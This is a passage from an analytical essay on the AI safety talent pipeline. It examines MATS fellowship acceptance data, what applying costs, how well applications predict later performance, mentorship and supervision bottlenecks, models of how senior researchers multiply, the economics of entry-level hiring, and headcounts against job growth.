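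The analyses agree on these totals, but their figures for subgroups are less reliable. The funnel page counts 638 empirical-track applicants who reached mentor review, while MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* counts 791. MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* states that the lowest scorers at that stage almost never made a ranked list, but its table shows that 19% of the bottom tenth did. Seven people appeared twice, which explains the difference between 2,203 applicants and 2,210 applications.

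The count of 189 capable people is probably too low. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* treats ranked lists as a better measure than offers because the size of the cohort limits only offers. Cohort size doesn't formally limit the lists, but a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank a fifteenth person. MATS's *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* covers the 25 groups that ranked at least five people, and just over half of them ranked seven or fewer.

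MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that 87 applicants completed the five-hour engineering test for the group that Anthropic and OpenAI ran jointly. The group ranked six people and made six offers, so it had no surplus as measured by ranked people per offer, however good the 80 people it rejected after the test were. Those 80 scored lower on average, 22 against 32, so the group was not choosing among equals. But other mentor groups ranked 29% of them, or about 23 people.

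The central filter will also have excluded some capable people, because it removed 1,187 applicants before mentors could review them. Mentors did see some low scorers who came by other routes. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a parallel selection process, and mentors ranked 57% of the 14 people in it who had failed the central filter. MATS also let through 118 other low scorers to top up the pool, and mentors ranked 11% of them. If mentors would have ranked 11% of the 1,187 as well, their lists would have held about 130 more people, bringing the total to 2.5 per offer. This estimate may be too high, since MATS could have chosen the 118 for strengths that their scores didn't reflect.

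A looser measure counts the 519 people who interested at least one mentor group, which gives 4.1 per offer. Some of them then did badly in a test or interview, so this is probably too high. A reasonable guess is that MATS had between 1.5 and 4 capable applicants for each place that summer. This is near the bottom of Hobbhahn's 2023 range of 2 to 20 suitable people per place. It also covers people fit for three months of supervised work, who may not be ready for a permanent job.

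### What an application costs

The other dozen or so applicants per place are there partly because applying is cheap. Yeedrag recorded spending 22 hours on MATS: 4 on the general form, 13 on questions from particular mentors, 2 on a coding test and 3 on a work test. At $50 an hour, that is $1,100 of time. With a 5% chance of success, the application is worth making if

value of a place > $1,100 / 0.05 = $22,000.

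The autumn 2026 stipend of $5,000 a month comes to about $11,500 over ten weeks, and MATS also pays for housing, meals and travel. Someone giving up a salary would have to value the career benefits highly for the program to be worth $22,000 to them, though many people trying to enter the field probably do.

Most applicants risk less than 22 hours, because the three-hour work test came only after a mentor had shown interest, when the odds of acceptance were much better than 5%. Yeedrag also reused polished text from the MATS form in other applications, and another fellowship, Astra, accepted the same references and coding score. Applications to six other programmes took between 3 and 17.5 hours each.

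In a queue like Harris and Todaro's, lowering the cost of applying makes the queue longer. If a place is worth $50,000 to everyone who might apply, cutting that cost from $1,100 to $200, or four hours of an applicant's time, raises the number of applicants per place from about 45 to 250.

Pivotal's guide includes a slightly fuller version of this calculation, meant to help people decide whether to apply:

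expected gain = P × (F + I − A) + V − C.

P is the chance of getting in. F is the stipend and covered expenses, I is everything else the applicant values about the fellowship, and A is what they would otherwise earn in those weeks. V is £10, a small allowance for what they learn by applying, and C is the cost of their time.

Pivotal's two imaginary applicants show who ends up in the pool. An undergraduate with a 2% chance of getting a place would give up £3,000 of part-time earnings and values the place at £15,500. After subtracting £80 for the time spent applying, the expected gain is £180. A young professional has a 10% chance but would give up £16,000 of salary for a place worth £17,500. Applying takes three hours, which cost £180, so the professional expects to lose £20. Only the weaker applicant should therefore apply, unless the stronger one can finish the form in two hours. Pivotal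 has since shortened its main form to under an hour, which should attract more busy professionals, but also more applicants of every other kind.

One commenter objected that many applicants already send out as many applications as they can bear, so each additional one takes the place of another application rather than a free evening. The commenter also suspected that a few applicants have good odds and most have almost no chance. MATS's figures fit that suspicion. Among applicants to the empirical track, mentors ranked 29% of the fifth with the highest central scores, 8% of the next fifth and 1% of the lowest fifth. The filter exaggerates the contrast, because it used the same scores to decide which applicants mentors saw. Still, very few applicants had close to the average odds.

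AI has made it even easier to apply. In MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?*, a detection tool flagged at least one answer as AI-written for 37% of the applicants whose text it could analyse. Mentors ranked 5.1% of people whose answer to the main question about their reasoning was flagged, compared with 9.7% of those whose answer looked human-written. The 37% is an estimate because such tools make mistakes, particularly when people use AI to polish their English.

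Employers see the same thing when they advertise jobs. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which draws on interviews, reports 670 applications for one special-projects post. A recruiter described candidates who could not discuss the experience on their CVs, and another organisation found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. A hiring manager elsewhere routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Twenty plausible CVs for a post suggest a surplus of capable applicants, but the work trials are a reason to expect a smaller one.

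### Do rejected applicants swell the count?

A commenter replying to Kane raised an old argument from software hiring, that employers overestimate how selective they are. In this argument, good people apply to one or two places and get a job, while weak ones apply everywhere repeatedly, so every employer sees the same weak applicants.

Rejection rates could be much higher because some people apply to several fellowships. Imagine five fellowships with 20 places each. One hundred strong applicants apply to one fellowship each, spread evenly, while 200 weak applicants apply to all five. Each fellowship then has 220 applicants for 20 places and rejects ten out of eleven, even though the whole field has only three people per place and every strong applicant gets in.

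In summer 2026, 567 MATS applicants, about 26%, had applied before. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of returning applicants and 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants made up nearly half of the people on ranked lists, which suggests that they are not mainly weak candidates who keep reapplying. Even without them, there would still be 13 first-timers per offer.

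Among people who reached mentor review in the empirical track, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-timers, even though the two groups' average central scores were almost the same (2.51 and 2.44). Mentors apparently saw something in the returning applicants that the score did not capture. These figures don't really support the analyst's view that the returning applicants' advantage came mostly from passing the early filters and that mentors saw the two groups similarly.

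Perhaps people improve between attempts, or perhaps only those who came close try again. Many may also have been good enough the first time and been rejected for lack of room, which would make them part of the qualified surplus. MATS asked only whether people had applied before, so its data can't separate these explanations.

The test also misses people who apply to several programmes in the same season, as many surely do. Yeedrag applied to seven and received three offers. Adding up applicants across fellowships counts such a person seven times, including as a rejected applicant at programmes that would have had to compete for them. So applicant pools do overlap, as the old argument says, but at least at MATS, the people who reapply are not the weak ones.

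### How well applications predict performance

All of this assumes that mentors' choices are a fair guide to who could do the work. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* tests how well application data predict the ratings that mentors later give their fellows for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. It reports an R-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the application data can account for, of 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 for three successive cohorts. The analyst summarised this as less than 25%, but two of the three figures are higher.

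Even the higher figures are weak, and small samples inflate them. Each regression covered between 55 and 67 fellows, with about five predictors for the first cohort and nine for the others. In samples that small, nine random predictors would on average explain about 14 to 17% of the variation. Five would explain about 9%, so the first cohort's result of 0.08 is no better than chance.

There is a large complication in the other direction, which statisticians call range restriction. Mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people all had strong applications. Height predicts little about which professional basketball players score the most points, because they are all tall, but it would predict a great deal if teams picked players at random. A standard correction, which assumes a straight-line relationship, is

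corrected R² = u²R² / (1 + (u² − 1)R²),

where u is how many times more spread out the predictors are among all applicants than among fellows. If applicants were twice as varied, MATS's 0.08, 0.34 and 0.26 would become 0.25, 0.67 and 0.59. Nobody has published the true value of u, so these are illustrations. They do show that a weak result among fellows is compatible with an application process that separates strong from weak applicants fairly well.

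The effect is visible earlier in the selection process. In the whole empirical pool, a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher central score than a randomly chosen unranked applicant 82% of the time. Among applicants who had already passed the filter, the figure was 68%. The 82% is partly circular, because mentors usually could not rank applicants who had failed the filter.

Range restriction also weakens one of the analysis's firmest recommendations, to stop relying on CodeSignal, a standard coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* found in three cohorts that the test predicted who got in but had almost no correlation with later ratings (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). The test might be useless, but we would also expect this result if a minimum of coding ability matters and nearly all fellows have it.

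The qualified surplus therefore has no clear boundary. MATS can probably tell a strong applicant from a hopeless one, and the analyst thought this was achievable, but called fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". Some of the 63 people on the waitlist would presumably have done as well as some of the 126 who got offers.

### Has harder entry meant better fellows?

If more people compete for each place, the winners may be better. Kidd has argued that they are, and that the bar at MATS rose in every round for four years. He cited the falling acceptance rate and steady increases in mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements.

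A critic at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs the forum LessWrong, thought the typical MATS fellow had been getting worse, and that half of a recent cohort could not explain why AI might threaten human survival. The critic did not take the falling acceptance rate as evidence of better fellows, because the more people want a place, the harder they work at looking good on whatever the programme measures. Better ratings could also come from MATS having recruited more mentors who mainly want machine-learning skill.

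Kidd rejected the claim about half the cohort but largely accepted the explanation for the ratings. More mentors now care mainly about running experiments well, and he thought this was good because most of the technical mentors the critic admired believed people could learn strategic judgement on the job. The critic agreed that people often could, but doubted the wisdom of recruiting those who didn't seem to care much about the danger.

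The later internal figures, from MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, give Kidd only partial support. Ratings are out of 10.

| Cohort | Completed applications | Average mentor rating | Fellows rated 8 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 1,184 | 7.20 | 22% |
| Winter 2024–25 | 878 | 7.34 | 33% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 7.16 | 25% |
| Winter 2025–26 | 1,296 | 7.52 | 40% |

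Ratings went up, down and up again across the four cohorts, and the two cohorts with fewer applications than the round before had the higher ratings. Four cohorts are too few to make much of that pattern, but it is not evidence that more applications produce better fellows. The latest cohort had the highest ratings of the four, and MATS kept up its standard while expanding, if mentors in different years mean the same thing by an 8.

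The ratings can't settle the critic's main complaint. According to MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, a single overall impression accounts for 60 to 80% of the variation in the four scores. A mentor who likes a fellow's experiments will tend to rate that fellow's knowledge of AI safety highly too. So both sides could be right if fellows are becoming better engineers but less interested in the reasons for the work.

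The acceptance rate is weak evidence of how many applicants could do the work. If a thousand unqualified people join the pool, the rate falls but the same people get in. Pivotal's guide reports an impression that the best applicants had become more exceptional, while the weakest person admitted was about as good as before.

### Empty places and rejected applicants

Kane thought an acceptance rate under 5% was harmful only if more than 5% of applicants could make meaningful progress. He believed more than 5% could, partly because MATS mentors had publicly marvelled at the quality of applicants. By this test MATS does turn away useful people, since mentors ranked 8.6% of applicants and the programme made offers to 5.7%. The gap is 63 people in one round, which is a substantial loss for a small field but far fewer than the thousands one might infer from the acceptance rates.

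Weronika Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) seems to contradict Kane. It reported that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, yet many also leave places unfilled. At least a few of the 15 to 20 policy and governance fellowships also leave places unfilled, which Zurek took as a possible sign that they struggle to find applicants who meet the basic requirements. Her evidence was her own research, which she had not yet published, and she did not say how many places were unfilled or at which programmes.

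If she is right, those programmes are applying a standard rather than running tournaments, whatever their acceptance rates. MATS in summer 2026 was different because people on its waitlist could move up only if somebody else declined or the programme found more room.

Zurek thought programmes were probably rejecting promising people for fairly random reasons, since their staff have little time for each of several thousand applications and even good selection methods predict performance only moderately well. Programmes that look alike can also want different people, as can mentors within the same programme. At MATS, some groups' ranked lists followed the central score closely and others ran almost opposite to it, though most lists were too short for the differences to be reliable. A fellowship can therefore reject a capable applicant and still have an empty place if the mentor with room wanted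 someone with different skills.

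## Is mentorship what limits AI safety hiring?

Mentors for short AI safety programmes are fairly plentiful, although people in the field often blame a shortage of mentors for its long lines of applicants. For summer 2025, 115 researchers applied to mentor at MATS, and only about half of them got to do so. Employers are short of experienced people who can run projects without help and supervise junior colleagues all year, and a mentor who gives a few hours a week to a fellowship doesn't fill that gap.

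### What employers told MATS

In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. John Teichman did all the interviews and wrote the report. MATS chose the organisations, focusing on technical work. They included labs, nonprofits, companies, think tanks and government bodies.

MATS found that training is a bottleneck at technical organisations, because senior staff have no time for more beginners. These employers look for people who need almost no supervision, most of whom are already experienced. A bad hire would waste senior staff's time as well as money, so employers rely heavily on references from trusted colleagues who have worked with the candidate, and give less weight to interviews, degrees and even publications. Fellowships are useful to employers partly because a researcher they know has watched the fellow work for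 three months.

If this is right, many rejected applicants did not lose a tournament, because the employer could have paid for them too.

The interviews also revealed exceptions. Some large, established organisations had the capacity to grow but could not get approval for more posts, so their applicants did face a fixed number of places. Frontier labs often assign engineers they already employ to build safety measures into products. Outsiders can't practise this work because it depends on the company's own systems, so more fellowships would do little to help. In policy, the main shortage was of people who both understood AI policy and had worked in government.

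MATS describes the study as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't give the number of interviewees who held each view. Employers may also prefer blaming a lack of supervisors to admitting that they found most applicants unimpressive. MATS has an interest in the result because it raises money to train newcomers, although a finding that employers can't absorb juniors doesn't help its case for training more of them. When a reader asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, the reply was that MATS had not formally checked.

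### Employers with money and too few people

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how dangerous they might be, appears to have this problem. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in summer 2026 that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but that a lack of people was holding it back. It had 35 staff at the time, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report on the interview. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, would have liked the field to have ten times as many people.

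Pay is not obviously the obstacle. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026), an advert for a research post, offered between $285,548 and $503,116 a year and was still online three months after METR posted it. The post may have been hard to fill, or METR may just have been hiring several people through the advert.

METR is short of people who meet its standard, but Barnes can't have meant that nobody applies for jobs like these. Money may still matter to the people METR wants. METR describes its base salaries as competitive with those at top AI labs, but its president, Chris Painter, pointed out that it can't offer shares. He thought more lab employees might join if governments set clear rules for outside testing. So METR may be short of qualified people who will work for what a nonprofit can pay, while the people it wants already have good jobs elsewhere.

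The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that researches the risks of advanced AI, has made a similar appeal. Its departing chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, ended *Reflections on AISI* by asking experienced research directors to "come and do my job". He also recommended the Institute to people early in their careers because they would get excellent mentoring there. The two appeals are connected, because the Institute can mentor juniors well only while it has enough research directors.

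In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's jobs page had eight listings. Four were calls for expressions of interest, including one for possible research directors, two were for leads, and one was for a senior engineer. The eighth, on the team that tests AI models for signs of misalignment, was open to juniors. But applicants at every level had to be able to work autonomously and to have finished a substantial research project in AI safety or security, according to Built In's copy of the advert, *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. The MATS interviews would lead us to expect this kind of junior hiring.

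Government employers must also follow hiring rules. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes special arrangements that helped the Institute compete for AI specialists. These began as a pilot and were then used at other organisations. Where slow or rigid procedures keep people out, a department can change those procedures much faster than it can train a research director.

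New laws could make the shortage worse. A bill in Massachusetts would require outside auditors to check AI companies' compliance every year and to assess the risk of catastrophe from their models about every four months. Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, found that too few people had the skills to staff such a demanding system, and that training more might take longer than many expect. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR staff would get employee-like access to the company. If METR still had about 35 people, a sixth of them were spending time on one company. Nat Purser, who works on audit standards at the nonprofit AVERI, thought the problem was serious but "not an insurmountable challenge".

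### Willing mentors, good mentors and supervisors

A "mentorship shortage" can mean that too few researchers want to mentor, that too few of those who want to are good at it, or that employers have too few people who can supervise permanent staff. MATS publishes information about its mentors that gives some evidence on the first two.

MATS planned to take 80 fellows for winter 2024–25. It received applications from 87 prospective mentors, whose rough estimates of how many fellows they each expected to accept on average added up to 223. Twelve advisers from labs, nonprofits, think tanks and grantmakers rated the prospective mentors from 1 to 10, usually concentrating on their own specialities. MATS generally accepted those who averaged 7 or more, plus some between 5 and 7 who would add variety to the research.

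MATS took about 38 mentors. If they wanted as many fellows as the average applicant did, they had room for about 97, and the 49 applicants MATS rejected had room for about 125. Most of the unused places were therefore with mentors MATS had rejected. That doesn't show that they would have been bad mentors, since MATS set the cut-offs partly to arrive at 80 fellows. MATS also considered applicants' specialities. It accepted 11 of the 18 who worked on overseeing and controlling AI systems, but only 7 of the 24 who studied models' internal workings, a subject it already had plenty of.

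MATS fell three short of filling its places, though, ending up with 77 fellows. Some mentors took fewer fellows than it offered them, and it couldn't fully make up the difference by offering more to other mentors and going to its waiting list. With 223 places on offer in principle, it could surely have found three more if it had accepted any willing mentor. At the margin, then, MATS was short of mentors whom it rated highly enough and who still had room when it asked.

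The number of mentors has since grown faster than the number of fellows. The first row below comes from *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* (Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues), which gives the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. The later rows use MATS's reported totals for summer 2025 and its plans for summer 2026. The final column is calculated by division.

| Round | Applied to mentor | Mentors | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
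|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | not given | 23 | 63 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 87 | about 38 | 77 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 115 | 57 | 98 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 (planned) | not given | 100 | 120 | 1.2 |

Kidd put the acceptance rate for mentors at 100% in summer 2022 and 27% for winter 2026. Selection is therefore now competitive for mentors too, although much less so than for fellows. If MATS were short of willing mentors, we would expect it to give each mentor more fellows, but the number per mentor has more than halved. This is partly because mentors share fellows. In the group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, dozens of researchers pitch projects, and several may supervise the same project.

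Money also limited MATS, at least early on. Rocket and colleagues call mentor time the limiting constraint, but they also report that in winter 2023–24 MATS could not afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted, and that the people it narrowly rejected were generally quite talented.

Employers who complain about supervision may still be right, because mentoring a fellow takes far less time than managing an employee. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group, two or three hours is not uncommon. The minimum adds up to 12 hours over a 12-week programme. A junior employee who needs five hours of a senior colleague's time each week for 48 weeks takes 240 hours, enough for the minimum meetings of 20 fellows. The five hours is a guess, but even if the true figure were two, a researcher could have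 time to mentor three fellows every summer but not to manage a permanent junior employee.

Short programmes also attract mentors who would rather not teach the basics. Arthur Conmy, a MATS mentor, told applicants that it was easier to steer their projects than to teach them from scratch how to work fast. Someone who can already work fast has less to learn from a mentor and is closer to employable.

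### How quickly supervisors can multiply

A supervision bottleneck should ease over time, because some of today's juniors will become supervisors. How quickly it eases depends on how many juniors each senior researcher trains, how many of those juniors become senior, and how long that takes.

Let N(t) be the number of senior researchers in year t. Each one's trainees yield a new seniors a year after a delay of L years, and seniors leave at a yearly rate d. The yearly change in their number is

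N′(t) = aN(t − L) − dN(t).

If the number grows at a steady rate r, there were fewer seniors L years ago by a factor of exp(−rL), which gives

r + d = a·exp(−rL).

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI safety, so these inputs are illustrative. Suppose 5% of seniors leave each year and each supervises three juniors at a time. If juniors stay for three years, one finishes per senior each year. If a quarter of those who finish become senior researchers in the field, a is 0.25, and the number of seniors grows by about 12% a year, doubling in a little under six years. If half do, a is 0.5, and the number grows by about 21% a year, doubling in a little over three years.

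| New seniors per senior per year (a) | One-year delay | Three-year delay | Six-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 16% | 12% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 21% | 15% |

Doubling *a* doesn't double the growth rate, because today's new seniors began training when there were fewer people to teach them. Speeding up training helps most when seniors are already good at training successors. Even then, if the number of people who want to enter grows by 30% or 40% a year, more and more people will be left waiting, even with every supervisor fully occupied.

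The number of MATS mentors more than quadrupled in two and a half years, which is faster than anything in the table. MATS can't have trained most of them in that time. It found researchers who were already working and asked them for a few hours a week. Finding more mentors this way will be harder once most of those researchers are mentoring.

The same arithmetic has a very different result in the faculty market. If a is 0.25 and the average career lasts 20 years, each senior AI safety researcher produces five successors, while an engineering professor trains 7.8 PhDs. Most of those PhDs have to leave academia because training them doesn't create new faculty posts. In the model of AI safety, each new senior researcher makes room for three more juniors, so producing many successors makes the field grow, as long as somebody pays for the new seniors and juniors. If the number of senior posts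 stopped growing, only one successor in five could get one, and AI safety would have a surplus much like the academic one.

The field can also recruit senior people from outside. If it did so each year at a rate of 10% of its existing seniors, growth in the case with a at 0.25 and a three-year delay would rise from 12% to 19%. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists two recent attempts: a paid residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders and a fellowship for senior security professionals. Hiring from within the field helps less. Several of METR's best-known staff had worked on AI safety for years before joining, and would probably be working on a related project if METR didn't exist. A lab that hired them away would ease its own shortage without increasing the number of seniors in the field.

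### Why employers may train too few newcomers

If good supervisors are so valuable, employers have a reason to train more of them, but an employer that trains someone may not get the benefit. *Superstars and Mediocrities* (Terviö, 2009) models a market in which nobody knows how talented a newcomer is until the person has done the job, and other employers can then see that talent too.

Suppose an experienced researcher of ordinary ability costs $150,000 a year and does work worth $150,000. A newcomer costs $100,000 and does $50,000 worth of work in the first year, so the employer loses $50,000. But one newcomer in five turns out to be exceptional and does work worth $400,000 a year from then on. An employer that tries out five newcomers loses $250,000 and finds one person who then produces $250,000 a year more than the ordinary researcher, which recovers the loss in one year.

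But the employer that paid for the trial may get nothing, because rivals can see who is exceptional and bid that person's salary up towards $400,000. The employer could break even if newcomers accepted lower pay for the chance of being discovered, or promised to stay afterwards at a moderate salary. But few people can afford to work for very little, and courts won't usually hold someone to a job they want to leave. So employers keep hiring the ordinary researcher. In Terviö's model, too few newcomers get a trial, mediocre people with a track record keep their jobs, and the few known to be excellent earn a great deal.

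This model would predict salaries of half a million dollars alongside many untried applicants. But we would expect the same pattern if frontier labs simply had a lot of money and needed experienced people, so the pattern alone can't show that Terviö's problem exists in AI safety.

Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, tested a similar idea with an experiment on oDesk, an online marketplace for freelance work. Pallais advertised data-entry jobs of up to ten hours and hired 952 people at random from about 3,800 applicants. Some of those hired received a brief public rating and others a more detailed public evaluation. Pallais then tracked all the applicants' work on the site for two months. Because hiring was random, comparing those who were hired with those who weren't shows the effect of getting a job.

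The inexperienced workers whom Pallais hired later found more work, asked for higher rates and earned more than those she did not hire. Detailed evaluations also improved workers' later prospects. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the experiment's benefits to the whole market exceeded its cost. An ordinary employer who hired so many unproven people would have paid that cost, while most of the benefit would have gone to the workers and their later employers.

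The experiment is good evidence that a first job can be worth more to the market than to the employer offering it, though it is weaker evidence about research. A few hours of typing show how fast and accurate someone is, but some employers MATS interviewed found even three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who works well only under close supervision. Because judging ability takes longer in AI safety, employers have a stronger reason to leave it to somebody else.

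Fellowships are partly a response to this problem. Donors pay for newcomers to have a trial, the mentor learns how good they are, and any employer can hire them afterwards. An employer that had paid for the trial would see it as a lost investment if the newcomer went to work elsewhere, but a donor who wants the field to grow doesn't need any particular employer to hire them.

### Do mentors profit from fellows' labour?

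If AI safety mentors gained as much from fellows' work as professors gain from their students' work, they would have a reason to keep many people waiting for jobs.

Mentors do benefit from taking fellows. MATS covers fellows' costs or finds another organisation to pay their stipends, so mentors get free help. In a survey of mentors by Rocket and colleagues, the four most common benefits were progress on their own projects, helping new researchers, learning to mentor and advancing AI safety in general. But 95% of the mentors said one more fellow would take time away from their own projects. They expected to get more of their own work done with fewer fellows, whereas a professor who loses a student may fall behind on a grant.

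Time probably explains most of the difference. A PhD student may spend a year or two learning and then several years producing results, while a fellow has 10 to 12 weeks to do both. The balance could change if fellows stay longer. MATS offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months, and has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for one. A trained researcher who works on a mentor's agenda for a year on outside funding is fairly similar to a postdoc.

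Mentors and their employers also get a close look at people they may want to hire, so they have a reason to welcome more applicants, since a bigger pool is likely to contain better ones. But they don't need the unsuccessful applicants for anything, and a lab could fill its junior posts more easily if good candidates were more common.

### Proposed remedies

Kidd has called for more research managers, who support and organise researchers' work without necessarily setting its direction. At MATS they meet most fellows and mentors every week, track progress and help with obstacles. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised a similar role for its alignment work, *Research Manager*, at £49,000 to £145,000 a year. In Rocket and colleagues' survey, the median mentor valued the help at $3,000 and reported accomplishing 10% more, with four extra productive hours over the programme. The median fellow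 valued it at $1,000 and reported gaining ten hours.

Four hours would cover a third of one fellow's minimum meetings over 12 weeks. So research managers at that time probably let mentors support the same fellows slightly better, or perhaps let every three mentors take on one more fellow between them. Managers may help employers more, since they could take over planning, hiring and staff problems for years at a time, but nobody seems to have measured this. Kane raises a more basic doubt, that the field would have to find and train managers just as it does mentors.

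Employers in the MATS interviews also wanted mentors to write standard evaluations of their fellows, covering research taste (judgement about which questions are worth pursuing), speed, communication and independence. They put little weight on academic references because, as one complained, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Pallais's results suggest that detailed public evaluations can help people with no track record. The evaluation form would need careful design, because MATS mentors' existing scores for four separate qualities mostly reflect a single overall impression. Mentors who know that a fellow's career depends on the evaluation may also become as generous as professors. Shared evaluations also would not help people who cannot get a mentor.

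Some employers suggested replacing part of the fellowship with four-week work trials. They thought this would let them see four or five times as many candidates, though less research would get done. For a 12-week fellowship, it would be closer to three times as many, unless mentors also supervised more people at once. A month is probably enough to find out whether someone can work with a particular team, but if three months isn't enough to tell whether they can work independently, a month won't be either. People with jobs would also find it hard to take a month off for a trial they might fail, so trials could favour students and the unemployed.

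Kane proposed getting around the shortage of people by paying for results. Researchers would post open questions on a public website, organisations would offer money for answers, and anyone could try to answer them. A newcomer who saw a $10,000 bounty from Anthropic would know that the question was worth several months of work, and a good answer would impress employers more than an application form. Software companies already use bounties this way, and some hire people who complete them.

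Somebody would still have to judge the answers. Kane suggested using a prediction market, a site where people bet on future events. An organisation might bet that no paper on its question would reach a certain number of citations. Researchers who had written a paper on the question would take the other side of the bet just before publishing it, and would collect the organisation's money if their paper reached that number. Kane was not fully convinced, and one commenter pointed out that citations favour people with academic connections and take a year or more to arrive.

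Nanda, who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows, doubted that bounties would save any time. Checking a solution takes a lot of work, and problems that are both important and precise enough for a bounty are hard to find. Nanda expected an hour of mentoring to produce more research than an hour of setting and judging bounties. Kane accepted that bounties might add to researchers' workload, because more people would write papers that needed review.

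A researcher without funding raised a further problem with bounties. The researcher would accept nine months of work on a salary of £40,000 a year with a probable £20,000 bounty at the end, but not nine months of unpaid work for a probable £60,000. The second option pays £10,000 more if all goes well, but a failure or a faster rival would leave the researcher with nothing. Bounties would therefore be much closer to a tournament than fellowships are. A fellow receives a stipend whatever the project finds, while bounty hunters fund their own work and most of those competing for the same prize earn nothing from it.

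Another commenter on Kane's proposal suggested looking for mentors among the fellowship applicants. Some of them have already published AI safety research without much help, and programmes could ask them to mentor beginners instead of giving them a mentor. This would be easy to try and would free a fellowship place for someone who needed the teaching more. However, MATS's advisers would have to be willing to give high ratings to people with short records.

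## Will AI safety's growing budgets become jobs?

A research grant rarely creates a professorship, because universities pay their permanent staff from other income. AI safety nonprofits can use a grant to hire a researcher, since they don't offer tenure. Growing budgets should therefore produce jobs more readily in AI safety than they did in biomedicine. Philanthropic funding for the field is on course to more than triple in 2026, but its workforce has probably been growing by only 30 to 40% a year.

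### How many people work on AI safety

McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) has the most detailed headcount. He estimated that the field had about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs, which count two half-time workers as one), up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on policy, advocacy and similar work. The 67 active technical organisations averaged about nine FTEs each. McAleese listed every organisation he could find and guessed how many people worked there after looking at its staff page, LinkedIn and published work.

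Growth from 400 to 1,100 in three years is 40% a year. But the 2025 list is more complete than the 2022 one, so some of the people it added were already working in the field in 2022. McAleese fitted curves to the 2025 data and got lower rates, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. Those are probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had its present staff from the year it opened, which puts 30 Google DeepMind safety researchers in the 2010 total. A range of 30 to 40% is reasonable, if slightly high.

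The total may also be too low. One commenter noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, perhaps because he kept finding people who had already been in the field. The commenter estimated that if the latest count also misses people, the true figure could be 50 to 100% higher, or 1,650 to 2,200. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from a change in his method, which weakens the argument.

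Some of the missing people may work at frontier labs. McAleese counted only full-time safety teams and found 40 technical researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Adding Meta and the labs' policy staff brings the total to 110. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, guessed from the companies' staffing that the people focused on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. Olson meant this to sound small, but a large airliner holds two or three times as many people as McAleese counted.

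Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for 2026, and Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists one among the things the field should publish. Growth of 30 to 40% from 1,100 would give 1,430 to 1,540.

LinkedIn's figures suggest that hiring has sped up. Its chief executive, Daniel Shapero, told a company conference that postings related to AI safety had risen by 91% in a year, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. But "AI safety" is a very broad term here. The report's examples include jobs that research fellowships don't train people for, such as a Google strategist for child and family safety policy and an Anthropic analyst who works on compliance with safety rules.

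When postings rise by 91%, the total number of jobs also grows by much less than 91%. Suppose a field of 1,000 people advertises and fills 350 posts in a year, 300 of them new and 50 to replace people who leave. It then has 1,300 people. If it advertises 91% more posts the next year, it will fill about 670, of which 65 replace leavers, and it will grow by 46%, compared with 30% the year before. Postings can miss some hiring as well. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025), from 80,000 Hours, explains that employers often say they would love to hire people with decades of experience but may not advertise those jobs.

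### New jobs and new fellows

Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026. If a field of 1,100 FTEs grows by 30 to 40%, it adds 330 to 440 jobs. That is enough for 13% to 22% of fellows, which is hardly better than the 12.8% of engineering PhDs for whom there are faculty jobs. The odds may be worse, because Zurek's total may not include policy fellows. Zurek gives it while discussing technical research, and guesses separately that several hundred people a year finish policy programmes.

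But fellows who finish and jobs that open are both hard to count, and most of the likely corrections narrow the gap between them. The field may be up to twice as large as McAleese thought. Employers also have to replace people who leave the field. Someone who does a part-time programme in the spring and a full-time fellowship in the autumn finishes two programmes but needs only one job. Many participants in part-time programmes are students who won't look for full-time work for a year or more.

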